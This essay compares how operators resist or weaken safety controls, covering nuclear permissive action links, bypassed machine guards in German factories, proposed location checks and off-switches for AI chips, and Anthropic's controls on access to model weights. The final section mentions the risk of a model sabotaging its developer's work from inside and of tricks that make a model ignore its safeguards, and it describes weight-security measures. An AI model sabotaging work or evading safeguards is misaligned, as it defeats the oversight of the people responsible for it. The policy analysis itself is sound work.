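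Sagan was less hopeful. In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract of his argument, he named three conditions that limit the safety of organisations with nuclear weapons. Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several devices to fail together. The systems are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes others. Finally, people in the organisation have parochial interests, which limit what it learns from accidents and near-accidents.

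The third condition concerns operators most directly. Sagan and other scholars of the military hold that armed services want resources, autonomy and control over how they fight. In Arceneaux's summary, these interests lead them to prefer delegative control, which gives them the weapons and frees them from depending on leaders in a crisis. He quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote that military leaders "prefer poverty with autonomy to wealth with dependency".

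Operators can use Sagan's first condition to argue against locks, because a lock is one more part that can fail. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe this accident but think pessimists conclude too much from such cases. They mainly criticize the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and overlooked interlocks and simpler designs. A coded lock is more like an interlock than a backup part, so the warning about redundancy only partly applies to it.

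Dulac and colleagues are just as critical of the optimists. They note that researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather and lose little, whereas in war speed competes with safety. They also distinguish reliability from safety, since people can do their jobs reliably and still make the whole system more dangerous. For example, a launch crew that promptly obeys every order that looks valid is reliable even when the order is false.

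Pakistan does not fit the claim that militaries prefer delegative control. Its army dominates the nuclear programme, yet it keeps warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Arceneaux attributes this to domestic threats, including political rivals and extremists. But the army's leaders are also the controlling authority, and they restrict their own units much as a president might. SAC did something similar in 1977 when it took the enable code away from its crews. An organisation's attitude to a control seems to depend more on whether it holds the code or has to wait for it than on whether it is military.

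### The explanations against the four cases

The operators' claims about reliability were strongest on predelegation, where even Blair, one of the military's severest critics, thought the American command system fragile.

Operators' claims that poor communications made controls unworkable were weaker for locks. General Lemnitzer accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might reach, although their codes would have had to travel over the same poor communications. That was reasonable if seizure was the greater danger there, but it means that he was weighing one risk against another and that locks were not simply unworkable. The US Navy was still resisting locks in the late 1980s, when one of its defenders cited excellent contact with submarines.

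The British evidence also counts against reliability as the main motive. According to Arceneaux, the RAF gained the ability to use its weapons without higher approval before British leaders feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy them. Delegation continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence justified the lack of coded locks on submarines by citing the number of people needed for a launch, not the risk that a lock would fail.

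Officers also had less relevant experience than their rank suggested. Slocombe (2006), in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*, points out that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which narrows the usual gap in experience between soldiers and civilians. Slocombe was a senior Pentagon official when the Navy installed its device. His point also limits how far anyone should trust civilian experts such as Wiesner, who had no experience of sending codes during a nuclear war either.

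Britain provides the best evidence that operators weakened controls to preserve their autonomy. In 1948 the chiefs of staff set up the Herod Committee, made up entirely of senior officers, to manage the new weapons. At the military's suggestion, the RAF received custody of all the components. In 1954 the chiefs told Bomber Command that it could mobilise its nuclear forces before receiving civilian authorisation. Slocombe acknowledges that professionals have an impulse to reject "outside interference", though he adds that outsiders have an impulse to interfere.

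Autonomy is only a partial explanation. In a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan wrote that strong militaries in some new nuclear states were unlikely to give up their power over decisions. The American military was already well established, yet the Joint Chiefs gave up a nuclear option in 1968 and the Navy accepted an outside committee's recommendation in the 1990s. Eisenhower gave the services advance authority, so they did not have to seize it, though they could have influenced him through the information they supplied. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* also describes that risk.

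Some officers took locks as an insult. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives them some support, writing that assertive control typically results from political distrust of the military. This helps explain why officials chose the word "permissive", and why the Navy found a lock easier to accept as a second check on the launch order. It does not explain why the Air Force itself put its Minuteman crews under a stricter lock in 1977.

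Friction explains why officers slept on duty and left blast doors open, but not why some locks were never installed. Nor were the zeros on the Minuteman panel a lapse by tired crews, since the manual required them.

Concern for readiness explains the most cases. Commanders in Europe accepted locks that let them disperse their weapons, SAC moved the Minuteman code to save on crews, and the Navy insisted on a device that caused no delay. But an officer can present almost any objection as a worry about readiness, so the arguments in memoranda are poor evidence of motive. The terms on which operators gave in are better evidence. In all three cases, by the time they gave in, the control no longer reduced readiness much or had brought some other benefit.

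Operators therefore probably weakened the controls mainly to preserve readiness, and their desire for autonomy strengthened that motive. The two motives are hard to separate because the Air Force, SAC's parent service, kept the Minuteman codes and the Navy designed its own device. None of the four cases includes a lock that did not reduce readiness but whose code only civilians held. The services' reaction to such a lock would have shown how much they valued autonomy for its own sake.

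### A worked example with invented numbers

An operator can judge correctly how well a lock works and still oppose it, even if it is good for the country. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over ten years a lock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking a valid order and a 1 in 2,000 chance of stopping an unauthorised use. The first figure allows for how rarely a president would give such an order. A blocked order would do 1,000 units of harm, and an unauthorised use would do 10,000.

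The expected harm from blocked orders is 1,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 unit. The expected harm that the lock prevents is 10,000 ÷ 2,000, or 5 units. Society is 4 units better off with the lock.

The operator bears only part of each harm, through blame, ruined careers or the deaths of its own people. Suppose it bears 60% of the harm from a blocked order, because the failure would be its own, but only 5% of the harm from an unauthorised use, which would fall mostly on others. It then expects the lock to lose it 0.6 units and gain it 0.25, so it opposes the lock. If it bore 20% of each harm instead, it would expect to lose 0.2 units and gain 1, so it would want the lock.

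| Who is judging the lock | Harm it causes | Harm it prevents | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Operator bearing 60% of the first harm and 5% of the second | 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Operator bearing 20% of each | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |

The lock, the dangers and the benefit to society are the same in both versions. With these numbers, the operator opposes the lock whenever its share of the harm from a blocked order is more than five times its share of the harm from an unauthorised use. The operator agrees with society if the two shares are equal, whatever their size.

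If the lock were ten times as likely to block a valid order, the harm it caused would rise to 10 units, and society should reject it too. Operators are in effect claiming this when they question the lock's reliability. A dispute over the lock is therefore about the odds only if people who bear both harms equally would also object.

How the two harms compare in size is partly a value judgement. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that experts can inform but cannot settle. The example also leaves out side benefits such as SAC's smaller crews, which can win an operator over without changing either share.

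### Missing cases

A collection of cases in which people weakened controls does not measure how often that happens, because failures leave more records than successes. A dispute over locks produces memoranda, hearings and angry articles, while a lock that crews accepted and used for thirty years leaves little for historians to find. The Navy's nuclear depth charges had locks, for example, but those locks appear in the public argument mainly as an aside.

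Andrew Bennett, writing about how case studies can help estimate nuclear risk, warns that the list of known close calls will remain biased and incomplete because so much is classified. He thinks a better list could still set a lower bound on the risk. Likewise, operators have probably weakened more controls than the public knows about. But secrecy may also hide controls that worked, so the known cases don't set a lower bound on the share of controls that operators weakened.

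The record offers no better evidence for the two chances in the worked example. No president has sent a launch order that a lock could have blocked, and there is no public case of a lock stopping an unauthorised use. *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, 2022) discusses the argument that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945 because no crisis has had high enough stakes. If that is right, other nuclear forces are as untested as the submarines on patrol.

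The four cases also come from only two countries and are not fully independent. The American cases involve the same Joint Chiefs and some of the same civilians, and the British and US navies share their missiles. Both countries have had stable governments and no stronger enemy army on their borders. Arceneaux expects a service's own preferences to matter most in such conditions, although he developed his theory for smaller nuclear powers than the United States. Operators elsewhere may therefore have less influence over controls than these cases suggest.

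Comparisons within a case are less vulnerable to these problems. The Navy accepted locks on depth charges but resisted them on missiles, and SAC had an open lock in 1973 but a working one by 1978. These comparisons can help explain why operators resist a control, but they don't show how common resistance is.

### Machine guards in German factories

Factories provide many more cases, since workers sometimes disable the guards that keep them away from moving machine parts. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues studied this practice for Germany's statutory accident insurers, using two questionnaires, in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). The full report is available from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body.

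The first questionnaire asked people in or around the metalworking industry to estimate how common tampering was. About 65% of the 940 respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other people attending training courses. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37% of guards were disabled at least some of the time, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*). The researchers relied on estimates because they judged it impractical to examine some 133,000 firms. Safety specialists working inside the firms gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

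For the second questionnaire, inspectors described 202 cases of tampering that they had found or that staff had pointed out. The sample probably overrepresents tampering that was easy to see, and it includes no untampered machines for comparison.

Most of the explanations for the nuclear cases have a counterpart in the factories, according to DGUV:

- *Readiness*: about 43% of the reasons that respondents to the first survey gave were to do with time, such as faster work, pressure to perform or higher output.
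- *Distrust*: nearly a third of the operators in the second survey saw the guard as harassment and thought their machine did not need one.
- *Friction*: when someone had disabled a guard for a special task, it stayed disabled during normal automatic running in 69% of cases.
- *Reliability*: for roughly 30% to 40% of the machines on which someone had disabled a guard for automatic running or setting up, there was no safe way to do that work with the guard in place.

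The survey did not cover autonomy in the sense that matters for armed services. However, managers were often complicit in the tampering, which firms tolerated in almost 60% of the inspected cases and expected of their operators in about 14%.

These results complicate the worked example. Machine operators bear much of the harm when a guard is missing, since they may lose a hand, so they should want the guard. Many disabled it anyway, partly because they thought the danger was small. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the hazard from tampering at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. An operator who underestimates the chance of an accident can reject a guard even when all the harm from an accident would fall on them.

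The researchers treated the inspectors' rating as roughly accurate and thought operators had come to expect no accidents after many days without one. Inspectors may have the opposite bias because they deal with accidents in their work. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on the 202 machines, though the researchers did not attribute all of them to tampering.

The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with a different questionnaire. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), the 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had disabled guards. This is lower than the 2006 figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the later survey covered many industries and counted machines instead of guards. The estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6%, so there is no clear sign that metalworkers had become more careful.

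Respondents to the later survey also estimated that guards were disabled on 33% of machines where managers tolerated tampering, and still on 22.9% where they did not. Firm size may explain some of the gap, since tolerance and tampering were both more common in small firms. The same people also supplied both answers, and those who believe tampering is widespread may be more likely to think their managers know about it.

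## Location checks and off-switches in AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). It is hard for US officials to know whether a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia is still there.

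Researchers and legislators have wanted AI chips to help enforce the rules. Some of their designs only report on a chip, while others could disable it. Nvidia has reacted very differently to the two kinds.

### Three designs

To verify a chip's location, a computer at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply is less informative, because a busy network can delay it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish most countries but not neighbouring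 data centres.

Nvidia already uses this design in its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the software as combining signal delays with telemetry, the data that servers report about themselves.

A renewable licence would go further. The chip would run for a set time or amount of computing, then stop or slow down until it received a new authorisation. This is still a proposal for AI chips. The closest commercial precedent is probably Intel's sale of server processors with some features locked until the customer paid for them.

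James Petrie's paper *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025) proposes building a similar check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each look for a valid authorisation, so the check would not depend on a single component. Petrie argues that manufacturers could make the blocks from standard circuit parts, but the paper describes a design, not a product. The chip would stop if nobody renewed its authorisation, so despite the paper's title, nobody would have to switch it off.

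| Design | What it does | If messages stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Estimates where the chip is | The chip keeps working, but its location is unconfirmed | In use |
| Renewable licence | Lets the chip run for a set time or amount of computing | The chip stops or slows when the licence runs out | Proposal |
| Embedded off-switch | Makes many parts of the chip check for authorisation | The chip stops when the authorisation lapses | Proposal |

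Location verification blocks nothing, so it is more like the tamper-evident seals on Minuteman equipment than a use control in the strict sense. The other two designs are use controls, and like a PAL, both require permission for the system to work. But a nuclear weapon stays locked almost all the time, while an AI chip makes money for its operator only when it runs, so the operator would depend on the controlling authority every day.

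The always/never problem therefore becomes a question of how long a licence should last. If each licence lasts 30 days, a buyer's chips keep running for up to 30 days after the authority decides to cut the buyer off, or 15 on average. A one-day licence would reduce that to a day at most, but a two-day failure of the licensing service would then stop every chip that depended on it, including those of compliant customers. A cloud company renting out 10,000 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would lose $720,000 a day while they were stopped.

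### The proposals of early 2024

Three publications brought these ideas into the policy debate in early 2024. In January, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US military, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They examined a renewable licence that a chip could check without a constant connection, and a limit on how many other chips it could work with at high speed. The limit was meant to let buyers use chips in small groups but not assemble the very large clusters that train leading models.

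In the same month, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made a broader case in *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argued that manufacturers could build on security features many chips already had, such as checks that the chip is running genuine software.

In February, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues from universities, research institutes and the AI company OpenAI discussed requiring several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips would carry it out. Their paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cited PALs on nuclear weapons as a similar mechanism.

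Their comparison fits only part of what a PAL does. Most arguments over PALs were about whether a distant superior should hold the code. Sastry and colleagues were interested in spreading consent among several parties, which is closer to the two-person rule. Harold Agnew's early lock combined both by giving each of two custodians half the code, but a licence for AI chips can use one without the other. If one government issues the licence alone, it gains power over the operator. Requiring several signatures also restrains the governments, which might make the licence easier for a foreign buyer to accept.

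### The Chip Security Act

Congress took up location verification, the mildest of the three designs. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. The original bill gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad.

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 was looser. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the department would have a year to act. It could require a "chip security mechanism" in software, firmware or hardware, or choose a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department could therefore comply with the Act without requiring any change to a chip, much as the government in the 1960s counted mechanical combination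 locks as PALs.

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, as nuclear inspections often are. Rehman also assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible but unproven. Both complaints may matter less than the wording that the mechanism must work "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. If a company can persuade the department that a technique is not feasible, the department need not require it.

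In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and former particle physicist who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

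Foster is the only public witness to those talks, and as a sponsor he had a reason to stress that his bill was practical. He also said that Nvidia's people never put anything in writing. But the argument does not depend much on his account. Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, so by March 2026 the association's largest member was already offering a tool for locating its chips.

The association could still have been partly right. Some of the many companies it represents may have had nothing comparable, and a service that willing customers install is easier to run than one that must reliably track every exported chip. The association could fairly call tracking on that scale "untested," but "potentially infeasible" was harder to defend for the milder options the bill also allowed, such as inspections and the companies' own statements.

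In the summer of 2026 Congress moved to put the Act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, together with two other measures against China. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

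Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures in the defense bill on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that Congress expected to release the combined bill within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so negotiators had apparently kept the choice between electronic and physical checks. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the act.

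### Nvidia's change of position

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected suggestions that exported chips should have off-switches. The company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that either a kill switch or a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a system, would give hackers access.

The same statement allowed for software that customers choose to run. Some people had compared an off-switch to the phone features for finding or erasing a lost handset. Nvidia answered that those features are optional and controlled by the owner. Later that year, the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a service that is also optional and controlled by the customer.

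Fleet Intelligence has since become less optional. Nvidia told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips when they are audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

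Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 of its data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. That is a substantial test, but a small share of the chips, since Nvidia sells millions of them. The company said it would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. It did not say when the new requirement would start. The requirement does not apply to American companies or, apparently, to the large established cloud firms.

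Nvidia has not reversed its position on off-switches, since Fleet Intelligence cannot turn a chip off. But in 2025 Nvidia distinguished acceptable software from a backdoor partly by whether customers could refuse it, and neoclouds that want Nvidia's chips will no longer be able to refuse Fleet Intelligence.

The timing suggests that political pressure had more to do with this than any technical discovery. The announcement came on a Monday. House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours the next day, and senators questioned him in public that Thursday. The topics included Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that lawmakers suspected of diverting chips to China. Huang said he did not believe it had done so.

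The senators gave him little credit for the announcement. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Scott asking whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had allowed it. Jim Banks, a Republican, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier Gain AI Act, which was meant to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, and now seemed to support the same idea. That act was separate from the tracking bill, but the lobbying explains why Banks doubted the company's new enthusiasm.

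Huang also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He could be right about both this and the smuggling if the chips leave through people who are not Nvidia's direct customers. Routine location checks would let outsiders test part of his claim.

### Who operates an AI chip

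An AI chip passes through more hands than a nuclear weapon does. Nvidia designs it, a cloud company buys it, and an AI developer in another country may rent it by the hour.

The cloud company is the operator, as the missile crew was in the nuclear case. If a licence failed to renew, the company would be left with idle machines and angry customers. The developer that rents the chip is a user with even less control. It would suffer from an outage or a data leak but have no say in how the check worked.

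BIS is the controlling authority for export rules, but it shares that role with Nvidia in the case of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia requires customers to run as a condition of doing business. This division would matter much more under a renewable licence. If Nvidia issued the licences, it could stop the machines of any licensed customer, including its competitors' suppliers and foreign governments. If BIS issued them, an American agency would have that power, and a foreign government that runs its own data centre would be an operator under another state's control, as NATO allies were with American bombs.

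Most of the public resistance has come from Nvidia and its trade association, which limits what the dispute can show about operators. Nvidia is closer to the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons than to the crews that held them, although Nvidia, unlike Sandia, earns more when it sells more. Neoclouds have said much less in public. They may have little choice but to comply if they depend on Nvidia for chips, so their compliance will be weak evidence that they accept the checks.

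The authority in charge of the controls may also be reluctant to enforce them. The March text of the Chip Security Act leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, also faced questions about the smuggling. At the end of Huang's hearing, the Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to testify on 17 December. A department that preferred exports to enforcement could choose the weakest check the text allows.

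### Sales and costs

Companies have reason to dislike controls that might drive buyers to foreign suppliers or delay shipments. For location verification, the direct cost looks small. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free, although the new rules will affect Nvidia's partners that do business in Malaysia and Singapore. The Act would also bind Nvidia's American rivals, so none of them could win customers by offering untracked chips.

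China matters less to this calculation than it seems to. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion there in the last quarter from less advanced chips. The United States already forbids selling the most advanced chips to China, so a check that keeps them out costs Nvidia no lawful sales there. It could cost Nvidia sales elsewhere if some of the demand in other countries comes from China. Nvidia gets paid for a chip even if someone later diverts it, and the harm falls mostly on others, so even an honest seller has less reason than the government to look hard for diversion.

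A control could also increase sales. Under the RAND proposal, the government might allow exports of controllable chips that it would otherwise block. Commanders in Europe had accepted locks on nuclear weapons partly because locked weapons could be deployed in more places. Congress has shown little interest in a similar bargain for China. The defence bill would both require tracking and ban Blackwell sales to China, so tracking would not give a chip access to the Chinese market.

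The commercial objection to licences and off-switches is stronger, because they can interrupt valid use. Few banks or hospitals would want to rely on a machine that stops when a foreign agency's server fails. Longer licences would help, though they would slow enforcement. A period of reduced speed before a complete stop would also help. Neither would satisfy a customer that fears a deliberate cut-off more than a technical fault.

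### Privacy

A location check requires only a chip's location and no information about what its user is computing. But telemetry can cover much more than location, and a customer that rents a chip may not know what its cloud company has agreed to share. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German guide to the new requirement, accordingly explains which data the service collects and what tenants should clarify with their providers.

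Designers can meet much of this objection by limiting what is reported to a chip's identity, its approximate location and the time of the check, and by letting outside experts inspect the software. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers to verify their own products, which at least gives the cloud company, though not its tenants, a part in the process.

A company that accepts location checks could reasonably worry that governments will later demand more. A chip's location doesn't show who is renting it, and at the hearing Scott also complained of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Commerce Department has addressed remote access in separate rules, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. Checking compliance with those rules requires information about customers, which is more sensitive than a building's address.

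### A switch that attackers could seize

Nvidia's security argument is a good objection to a remote off-switch. A mechanism that lets one authority stop thousands of chips is valuable to anyone who can take it over, and an attacker who did could cause an outage across many countries at once. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this danger when they discussed remote enforcement in 2024.

The argument is much weaker against location verification. An intruder in a read-only tracking service might learn where the chips are, which is a real loss of security for some customers, but could not use the service to stop the chips. By denying off-switches and backdoors together, Nvidia made the case against the most dangerous design but not against the one in the Chip Security Act.

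Advocates of licences can reply that chipmakers already hold powerful secrets: the keys they use to sign official software so that a chip can recognise it. Chipmakers have to protect these keys because so many customers rely on them, and a licensing system would add to that existing responsibility. The consequences would be more immediate, however, because customers can usually postpone an update but could not postpone the end of a licence. Requiring several parties to sign each licence would make misuse by one of them harder but also create more ways for a renewal to fail.

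### Foreign distrust

China's reaction shows that this problem can appear early. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China under US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. In August, Chinese state media raised the possibility of remote shutdown, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

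Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contained an off-switch. Beijing had another reason to raise doubts about the chip, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, the Chip Security Act gave the Chinese regulator an argument even while it was only a bill. In its denial that August, Nvidia told Beijing that its chips had no such features and told Washington that they should never have them.

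China's opposition has not softened since. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Supporters of the Act can answer that it is meant to keep restricted chips out of China, so it should not be judged by whether China approves. Warren described the aim as knowing where each chip ends up, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

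That answer does not cover buyers in friendly countries, who are the ones the checks would affect. A government in Southeast Asia or the Gulf might accept chips that report their location but still worry that a later update, or a later president, could make the chips' operation depend on those reports. Export controls already give Washington some of this power, because it can refuse to license the next shipment. But a refusal leaves the buyer with the chips it has, whereas an expiring licence could disable chips it has already paid for.

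Openness can reduce distrust of software more easily than distrust of hardware. A buyer's engineers can examine a location program and watch what it sends, but they would find it far harder to confirm what thousands of tiny circuits inside a finished chip will do. Petrie's off-switch would therefore need more trust from a foreign buyer than the tool Nvidia now requires.

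## Limits on who can reach model weights

Limits on access to model weights are mostly rules that an AI laboratory sets for its own staff, whereas an expiring chip licence would give a government power over a company's machines. The laboratory's executives and security team are the controlling authority, and its researchers are the operators. These limits may meet resistance because many researchers need the weights every day and the company competes on how fast they work. Setting the rules itself may still make a laboratory more willing to accept them, since the US services gave in more easily when they kept the code or designed the device themselves.

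### Why laboratories guard the weights

Most people use a commercial model by sending requests to computers that the company or its partners control. The company can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without these safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this as the reason for guarding the weights. Anthropic was mainly concerned about people who want help making biological weapons, who would probably need many long exchanges with a model.

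OpenAI has described a similar policy. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a company statement saying that outsiders reach its most capable models through an online interface so that the weights "remain controlled".

The usual standard for securing model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack the weights and judged how feasible each was for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's security firm. They also defined five security levels. Level 1 stops only amateurs, level 3 is meant to hold against crime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to hold against a capable state that has made the laboratory a top priority.

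Laboratories do not announce which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic came closest in a February 2026 risk report, where it wrote that it aimed to protect its weights against most non-state attackers. Defending against states and the best-placed insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". That puts the company below level 4. Whether it reaches level 3 depends on how much importance one gives to insiders.

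### What the published controls do

Anthropic's main set of protections, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. The company first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed it.

The security half of the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic must work out who might attack and how, restrict and monitor access, arrange audits, and ensure that partners running its models meet the same criteria. It also expected to need 5–10% of its employees working on security, and had 5.2% when the standard took effect.

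Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to meet the standard. The table lists some of these, along with other controls from Anthropic's 2026 risk report. The entries in the last column are inferences.

| Control | How it works | Likely cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | An employee who needs the weights uses a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval, which expires automatically | Waiting, and interruptions for the approver |
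| Limits on outgoing data | The network restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights | Slower transfers of large files |
| Isolated systems | Barriers separate sensitive systems from others, and only approved company devices can log in | Less choice of where and how to work |
| Approved software | Staff computers run only programs that the company has cleared | Delays in trying new tools |
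| Logs and alerts | Security staff collect records of access, and software searches them for unusual patterns | Little delay, but less privacy |

Two-person approval is looser than the nuclear two-person rule, because the second person does not stay to watch. At Anthropic, the second person approves the request beforehand, and the company then relies on the time limit, logs and alerts.

The limits on outgoing data work because weights are very large. Suppose a hypothetical model takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second could send it out in about four and a half hours. If the company capped the connection at a hypothetical 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary, planned to tighten them, and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside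 connection.

### The insiders left out

On 14 May 2025, about a week before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered. The change is in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders".

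The footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Everyone else on the staff is a "basic" insider. The standard therefore covers attempted theft by a receptionist but not by a researcher who works with the weights.

The standard covers people who try to steal the weights without authorized access, like a thief at a nuclear bunker, but excludes researchers who can request access, like the pilot entrusted with the weapon. The requirement for approval by two people still restricts these researchers, but Anthropic gave up the obligation to show that its measures would stop them.

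The change log gives a reason for each danger that ASL-3 addresses. On weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that gets the model to ignore its safeguards than through theft, and it judged that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. On models that can do AI research, it worried mainly that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

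The second reason is sound but limited. The first is weaker because, although having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, a single thief could publish the weights and give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

Critics were struck by how many people the definition might cover. One estimated that hundreds of people have both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights, including people at the cloud companies whose data centres hold them. Others replied that the policy treats cloud companies as outside partners, not insiders. That seems right, since Anthropic requires those partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but it does not address the concern about Anthropic's own researchers.

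The timing also suggests that the company may have narrowed the standard because it could not meet the old one. In 2025 Anthropic said that the danger did not warrant protection against these insiders. In February 2026 it said that it had not achieved such protection. Both statements can be true, but the second makes it more likely, though it does not prove, that difficulty played a part in the first decision. But the policy also allowed temporary measures that gave the same assurance, so failing the old test might not have delayed Claude Opus 4.

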